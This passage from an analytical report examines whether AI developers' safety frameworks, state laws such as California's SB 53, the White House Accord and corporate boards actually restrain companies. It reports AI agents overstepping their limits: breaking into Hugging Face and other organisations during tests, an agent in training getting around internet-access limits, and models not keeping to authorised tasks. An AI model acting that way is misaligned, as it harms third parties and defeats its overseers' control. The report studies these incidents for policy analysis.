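- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
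- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. The second promise is especially easy to escape, since a single secretive competitor could keep Anthropic from having strong evidence about every competitor. According to the policy, the situation that motivated the change, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped its earlier promise before keeping it had hurt the company.

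### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' reply

Two of Karnofsky's reasons were that the old policy pressured the company to judge its models below the line, and that a lone pause in the "grey zone" might only look like a false alarm.

Karnofsky thinks it would have been worse for Anthropic to keep the promise and use its escape clause later. He expected that hardly anyone would be alarmed, and that other companies would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Waiting would also have left staff with two incompatible plans, the one they were following and the one the company still officially promised. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. But he admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that.

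Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but giving their own view, disliked the change at first but partly came round to it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since doing so under the old promise would have drawn heavy public scrutiny. They were less concerned than others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They valued the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but they did not expect an admission of unacceptable risk in a report to alarm people as much as a pause would. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

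Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. thezvi reports that people who doubted this were often dismissed, and argues that Anthropic gained support from a promise it later broke. On this view, a promise that a company can withdraw at will is only a statement of its intentions at the time, not a commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, said he had always considered the policy empty.

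Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks a company that breaks a promise for good reasons should still lose some trust. Karnofsky's argument that people should judge each revision on its merits doesn't really answer this. A promise is useful to others because it holds even when the person who made it has changed their mind about the merits.

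A revocable promise can bind a company for as long as breaking or withdrawing it would do the company more harm than keeping it, so the critics' argument goes too far if it means that such a promise can never bind. The ASL-3 safeguards against misuse seem to have met this condition, since they took a lot of work but were achievable. The promise to pause did not meet it. Keeping that promise might have lost Anthropic its position in the industry, while withdrawing it led to some bad headlines and lost the company the trust of people like Habryka.

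### A threshold crossed after the penalty had gone

Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic declared that it had reached the most serious threshold in its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a document that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November as it prepared to go public. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet its threshold for automated AI research. In the new version, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

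The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better chips and methods would normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, that scale would have to grow by a factor of 81 in a year instead.

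After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, the outside group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining the cause of the speed-up would have helped rivals go faster too.

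Karnofsky wrote that a finding like this would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead had to pursue security and monitoring projects that it had already planned. It would have had to delay its models only if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy also calls for outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report once it covers a model that crosses the threshold. But Zinner notes that Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. Because the company had met the threshold without having a model that did, the review may also have been postponed.

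Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer triggered a pause. The November declaration is good evidence for this, because Anthropic said it had met the threshold even after narrowing it in July. A sceptic would point out that Anthropic admitted to a dangerous capability only after removing the pause that the admission would have triggered. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they differ over whether a candid warning is worth more than a promise to stop that the company would probably have withdrawn anyway.

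### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in hacking. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

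On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It classed its Astra model as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

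The classification can't have delayed the release by much, since it came only two days before. If the framework slowed Astra down, it did so in August, when OpenAI expected the model to be Critical and was preparing safeguards for it. But the company was rewriting its framework in the same weeks, as Constantin reported. The sequence of events fits both the explanation that OpenAI held Astra back until it met a standard and the explanation that OpenAI wrote a standard Astra could meet by the planned date.

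The August pauses also had another cause. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and the pauses came soon after the company found out. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so it would probably have stopped some of its training even without a framework. The split release is the clearest sign of the framework's influence. OpenAI had written years earlier that such a model would need special safeguards, and it withheld abilities that some security companies would presumably have paid for. But a simpler explanation for withholding them is that few companies would want strangers to commit crimes with their most powerful hacking tool.

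### The September pause and the shelved model

In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web browsers. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent in training that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), links it to intrusions over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

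The framework required protection against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, so a pause was consistent with it. But both news reports describe the pause as a reaction to things that had gone wrong. A company without a framework would also have had reason to stop, because each new intrusion could bring lawsuits, an official investigation and angry customers.

At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved a finished or nearly finished product while Google went on releasing models.

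OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the case that would refute the sceptics, in which a company gives up something it wants because of a rule in its framework. OpenAI fairly clearly gave something up, but the link to a rule is missing. It may have shelved the model because the framework demanded it, or because the product was faulty and the company was already in trouble over similar faults. Customers have good reasons to avoid an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, since it might delete their files or break into someone else's system on their behalf. The framework could also have contributed less directly, by making sure that somebody ran the tests and that the results reached people who could stop the release.

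### Anthropic's pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The next month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. As with OpenAI, the break-ins are enough to explain the pause, whether or not the policy played a part.

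The restraint Anthropic announced on 30 November is harder to explain. The company was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it had also pushed back the full internal use of a frontier model and paused general releases. According to Reuters, Amodei said the company would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

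Nothing in the published policy clearly required any of this. Version 3.4 says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in cases that its conditional promises don't cover. Amodei denied that a safety or security incident was behind the training delay. That leaves several possible causes, and most of them arose in the same month:

- Anthropic had declared on 10 November that it met the threshold for automated AI research. Its new 14-day wait before a model may help improve later ones deals with exactly that danger, so the policy may have shaped the decision without requiring it.
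- Amodei was asking Congress for a law that would slow the whole industry. A company that asks for a speed limit looks foolish if it keeps accelerating.
- The company was under public attack. On 18 November, the day before it sold shares to the public for the first time, critics led by the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing it of taking dangerous risks. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that more than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Both of them work for the centre.
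- A company with 18,000 security problems had plenty of ordinary reasons to spend time on security.

Investors don't seem to have forced the delay or punished it. The share sale had raised more than $81 billion, and the price was up about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as the price had been falling the week before, but it suggests that a short delay may cost a leading company less than its executives tend to fear.

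In April, thezvi promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is short for an extended period, but longer than most critics expected. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Amodei's examples, which include very strict filters on biology questions and the delay of an earlier Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

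Cases where a company held back without a rule requiring it can't show that frameworks bind, though the company may deserve more praise than one that obeys a rule. If anything, these cases suggest that a few executives' judgement mattered more than the text of the framework. Those executives could have decided differently in November without breaking any published promise.

### What caused the restraint

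| Episode | What the text required | Cost of keeping to it | What the company did | Did it change the text first? | Likeliest cause of any restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing deadline, 2024 | Tests every three months | A few days' work | Missed it by three days | No, it relaxed the deadline afterwards | None |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Protection against theft, including by some insiders | Possibly a delayed release | Released Claude Opus 4 on time | Yes, eight days before | The framework, for the parts it kept |
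| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Full safeguards whatever rivals did | Nothing yet | Added the clause, apparently without using it | Yes | None |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Stop if safeguards fell behind | Possibly years of delay | Dropped the promise | Yes, before anything triggered it | None |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Halt until a Critical standard existed | Unclear, perhaps months | Paused some work for weeks, then released a restricted version | It was rewriting the text at the time | The July incident and the framework together |
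| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | Protection against a model's misbehaviour | Lost research time | Stopped most work with tools on its best models | Unclear | Incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards before release | A lost release | Shelved the model | Unclear | Bad test results soon after the incidents |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | No clear duty to pause | Several weeks of some training | Paused it | No | Incidents |
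| Anthropic's delays, November 2026 | No clear duty to delay | At least six weeks | Delayed training and paused general releases | No | Its leaders' choice, perhaps influenced by the threshold |

The restraints that required the largest sacrifices followed incidents or decisions by company leaders. When only a framework's text prevented a company from doing something valuable, the company usually changed the text first. The only large sacrifice a framework might have forced was a pause by Anthropic, which never happened because the promise to pause did not last long enough to be tested.

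The frameworks worked better when their demands were modest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. The company had been only moderately confident of success, but reported in October that it had finished almost three months early. Anthropic both set the target and graded the result, and the work did not delay a product. Still, this is the kind of result Karnofsky hoped ambitious but achievable goals would produce.

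The influence of customers is hard to separate from the other causes. Customers want stronger models soon, which pushes companies to release early, but they also want agents that stay within their instructions. Demand for such agents probably helped keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. It would have given a company no reason to keep a safeguard that protects only people other than its customers, such as a filter on questions about making a virus more infectious.

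Lawsuits over AI systems that escape their developers' control had reached the courts by November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The lawsuits came too late to explain the pauses of August and September, though company lawyers could have anticipated them in July. In February, a watchdog group had complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. By then, California had made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework, but a developer could still stay within the law by rewriting its framework first.

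## Does law make companies' own safety frameworks enforceable?

Before 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety framework risked its reputation but not a fine specifically for the breach. California changed this on 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. The law penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework, but it lets the developer decide most of what the framework says. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, while the European Union has imposed safety duties that a company can't change by rewriting its framework.

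### How California's law works

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these companies to do the following:

1. Write and publish a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.
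2. Follow that framework.
3. Publish a summary of their risk assessments, and of any part outsiders played in them, by the time they release a new model.
4. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
5. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

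The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is.

SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must discuss but sets no minimum level of safety. Larch, the invented company from the earlier examples, must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, but it can set the threshold at a score of 60 or 90 per cent. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

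Larch can also change its framework. If the change is material, Larch must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. Suppose the framework promises a month of outside testing, and Larch's new model, Heron, is running late. On a plain reading of the law, Larch could cut the month to a week, release Heron seven days later, and publish the revised framework and its reasons three weeks after that.

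The law does make it harder to change a framework quietly, which Zhu found companies had often done. A large developer that makes a material change must now publish the modified text and a justification. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no similar exception to the duty to comply with the framework.

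Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

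### What a violation can cost

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have judged the model itself, as well as whether the company followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The removal supports the sceptics' claim that company frameworks set the upper limit of what the law requires, although legislators may also have wanted the two states' rules to match.

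The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write a framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, while others must show in some other way that they comply.

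| Rule | Who writes it | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | The attorney general, with reports to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | A state office and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The EU sets the duties, and the company writes a framework to meet them | The Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

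A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, less than the largest developers now earn, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's $3 million fine would equal about 79 minutes of its revenue, and the European maximum of $600 million would equal about 11 days.

Larch expected to lose $50 million in sales if it delayed Heron by a month, and $10 million in other business if it broke the rule. Under the compliance inequality, a $1 million fine would not make Larch wait even if California caught every breach, because breaking the rule would lose it only $11 million, compared with $50 million for waiting. If Larch had revenue of $20 billion and faced the European maximum, a 7 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to make it wait. A regulator would rarely impose the maximum, though, and the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026,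 so companies can't yet judge how likely it is to fine them.

Fines for several violations could add up in California, but Larch would have to face about 40 maximum fines for the delay to be worthwhile. Breaking the law could also hurt a company more than breaking a voluntary promise. Customers' contracts often require suppliers to obey the law, and a company that sells shares has to tell investors about serious legal risks. SB 53 may therefore restrain companies more through the risk of losing customers and investors than through its fines.

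Illinois's SB 315 adds a stronger check by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. California also passed a law on AI auditors in 2026. These audits are the best candidate for a legal duty that goes beyond companies' earlier promises, but Anthropic's policy already included a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its procedures. As in the chemical industry, much will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that Larch followed its own procedures could approve the company even if those procedures were very weak.

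### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first whose hacking ability it classed as High under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

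The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about what triggered the safeguards. The Midas Project thought a High rating in hacking was enough. OpenAI thought the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards applied when high hacking risk occurred "in conjunction with" this autonomy. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the report was meant to clarify it.

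Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide how autonomous the model was. OpenAI said its tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. But it said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on tests it considered reasonable substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

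OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to cause trouble by itself. It is weaker as a reading of the framework, because it adds a condition that OpenAI explained only when it released the model. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified an unclear rule beforehand. OpenAI could have done so easily, because SB 53 would have let it amend the framework and give its reasons up to 30 days later.

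SB 53 doesn't specify how judges should interpret unclear wording in a company's safety framework. Accepting any reasonable interpretation by the company would reward vague drafting, which Stelling and colleagues found throughout the industry. If judges instead read unclear wording against the company, as they often do with contracts, companies would have a reason to write more precisely or promise less.

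The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By December 2026, the office had announced no SB 53 penalty over the model. It may have accepted OpenAI's interpretation, thought the case too small, or still been investigating.

### Why a company keeps two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promises in this framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the new document explained how its practices fit "specific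 regulatory requirements". Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

A company has good reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from its legally enforceable framework. Lawyers in California and Brussels want fixed definitions, while safety researchers want to change a test as soon as they find a better one. A voluntary policy can also include an ambitious goal that the company might miss. If Larch thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of building a new safeguard by June, it might publish that goal in its voluntary policy but leave it out of the document that the attorney general can enforce.

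The arrangement also lets a company keep its most impressive promises in a document the law may not cover. If only the compliance document counts, the company can drop a promise from its voluntary policy without giving California a justification. But the voluntary policy may count too. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also isn't limited to one document.

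In September, the Midas Project made a new complaint alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, partly by publishing no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said that framework had no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

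This complaint should be easier to settle than the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers in the reports. If OpenAI never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them but left them out of the reports, compliance depends on whether the reports still summarised the assessments well enough. If OpenAI were fined the maximum once per model, it would pay $3 million.

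The law seems to have widened what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's compliance framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not treat in the same way. The four dangers match those that signatories to the European Code of Practice are told to assess, so European law is probably part of the reason. However, the missing tiers make it doubtful that OpenAI's conduct changed to match its promises.

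Anthropic's case is no clearer. It dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for that change seven months before Newsom signed the law. A $1 million fine would hardly have affected the decision, since keeping the promise could have meant years of delay.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that his office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law.

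On 16 November he sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies. Unfair competition law lets California treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive business practice, even if the promise isn't in a document that SB 53 covers.

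SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which took hundreds of agents more than two days but injured nobody. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

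The penalties per violation are also smaller under the older law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, each defendant could owe $250 million.

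Bonta has also asked the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that the court could order better monitoring of agents and other safeguards. Such an order would bind OpenAI much more tightly than a framework, because the company couldn't amend it alone.

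OpenAI disputes the state's account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to technical reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them, and such cases often settle.

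The lawsuit still shows that a state can take a leading developer to court over how it tests models internally. It is weaker evidence for laws based on frameworks, because Bonta acted after a public disaster and relied mainly on laws that California would have had anyway.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding. It was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

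The Accord says what the companies "should" do, sets no deadline and gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores it. If Larch says it will have an outside auditor by March, anyone can check in April whether it has one. But it can go without one for years and still claim to agree that AI companies should have auditors.

The US government uses much stricter tests when it makes security agreements with foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of federal departments, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can allow a risky purchase if the parties accept conditions, such as keeping customer data in the United States. Before relying on such an agreement, the committee must by law consider whether the terms are likely to be effective and whether officials can verify, monitor and enforce compliance.

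The Accord does poorly on all of these:

- **Effective.** It calls for "robust internal controls" but doesn't say what the controls must prevent. A company could have a board committee and an auditor and still run dangerous tests in a badly secured environment.
- **Verifiable.** An outside auditor could verify a lot, but the public would need to know what the auditor had examined and found. Without a common standard, one company's auditor might test its safeguards while another's only read its policies.
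- **Enforceable.** Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord, but an overseer can't fine a company for breaking a document that creates no legal duty.

CFIUS does enforce its agreements. T-Mobile, whose largest owner is German, accepted security conditions in 2018 as part of its plan to merge with Sprint. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million fine against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and for reporting some incidents late.

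The committee can demand such terms because the buyer needs its approval, and it can recommend that the president block a deal. The six companies that signed the Accord already had their models, chips or data centres and did not need to sign to get approval for anything. A government could gain some of the committee's bargaining power by attaching safety conditions to something the companies want, such as a large contract or permission to build a data centre.

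The Accord might have some legal effect through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a signatory falsely advertised that it had adopted the Accord's controls, the FTC could treat this as deception. But looser wording would make the deception harder to prove.

### Washington and the states

The federal government has also tried to stop states from passing stricter rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters of a ban tried to add a similar clause to the annual defence bill. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed the clause. Congress passed the bill without it.

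In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. But the order gave companies some reason to think state rules might not last, and a company that expects a rule to disappear will be slower to spend money on following it.

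A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. A single developer can't easily escape a national rule, and Congress could set larger fines or require companies to wait before releasing a model. California's law already lets a developer meet a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if the state finds the federal standard at least as strict and formally accepts it. The danger for the states is that a federal law could cancel their rules and put little in their place.

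In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI might have concluded that the law was too weak, or it might have wanted to influence amendments that legislators were likely to make anyway.

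### Laws that gather evidence

SB 53's defenders see it partly as a way to learn what later laws should require, so it may be unfair to judge it by whether it has already restrained a company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, writes that if legislators regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be hurt in the meantime. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives officials some power to check it. On this view, the law is a first step, and California will need better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

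*Trust but Verify* has several contributors who have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, which is a reason to read it carefully, but its argument is good. In 1989, American power companies could compare decades of reactor inspections, while a legislator writing an AI law in 2025 had only a few years of voluntary reports, each based on the company's own tests. Even a weak duty to publish could show which safeguards are common, what they cost and where companies disagree.

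SB 53 keeps much of the evidence from the public, though. Companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe and justify what they removed and keep the originals for five years. The reports on internal use and critical incidents are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it must combine and anonymise them, so a reader might learn that several models had evaded monitoring but not which companies had trained them.

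Officials can see more than the public, but they still depend on what companies tell them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general still didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered his detailed questions. OpenAI says it has briefed his office several times. It did tell the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which makes the Hugging Face attack look less like an isolated accident.

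Lawyers may now get more information through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Ho told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. It could also reveal release schedules and internal arguments about safeguards, though a settlement before trial could keep most of them private.

The evidence will strengthen later rules only if legislators act on it. They could require companies to report every serious escape from a test environment, even if it injured no one, and to publish a weaker framework at least 60 days before using it. Larch would then have to either follow its old rule or delay Heron until it could use the new one.

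## Can boards, trusts and employees stop a company?

A company's directors and staff usually know about a dangerous model long before a regulator does, and can object while there is still time to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave people outside the business a formal say over who runs it. But a legal right to say no restrains a company only if the people who hold that right can use it without losing the staff, money and models they are supposed to control.

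### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later added a business arm to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept legal control and owed its duty to the mission, not to investors.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. AGI here means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

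OpenAI's promise to step aside for a rival that shared its values and was close to AGI would have required a greater sacrifice than almost any other promise in the industry. But OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival met those conditions, and no outsider could make it act. It never stepped aside. Euronews (2026) reports that the promise was missing from the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026.

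### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

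Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and held a licence to its technology. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. If the board had held firm, it would have kept the models but lost most of the people who could improve them, while Microsoft carried on with the same technology and much of the same staff.

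The employees' threat to leave was credible because so many of them made it together. An engineer who leaves with 700 colleagues for a laboratory that is ready to hire them all gives up much less than one who quits alone and loses both a job and a team. The employees were in something like an assurance game, where each person is more willing to act if others will too, and here that worked against the board.

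An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and, according to OpenAI's summary, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode therefore doesn't show that staff would revolt against a board that blocked a dangerous model. The directors also gave employees almost no explanation, and a board that could show them alarming test results might have kept more of their support. Even then, a long pause would threaten the value of employees' shares, and a rival could offer them jobs.

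### What the attorneys general added

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan, because they oversee charities in their states. Both let it go ahead in October 2025 after securing concessions.

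The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it but can still appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI also accepted several conditions on safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
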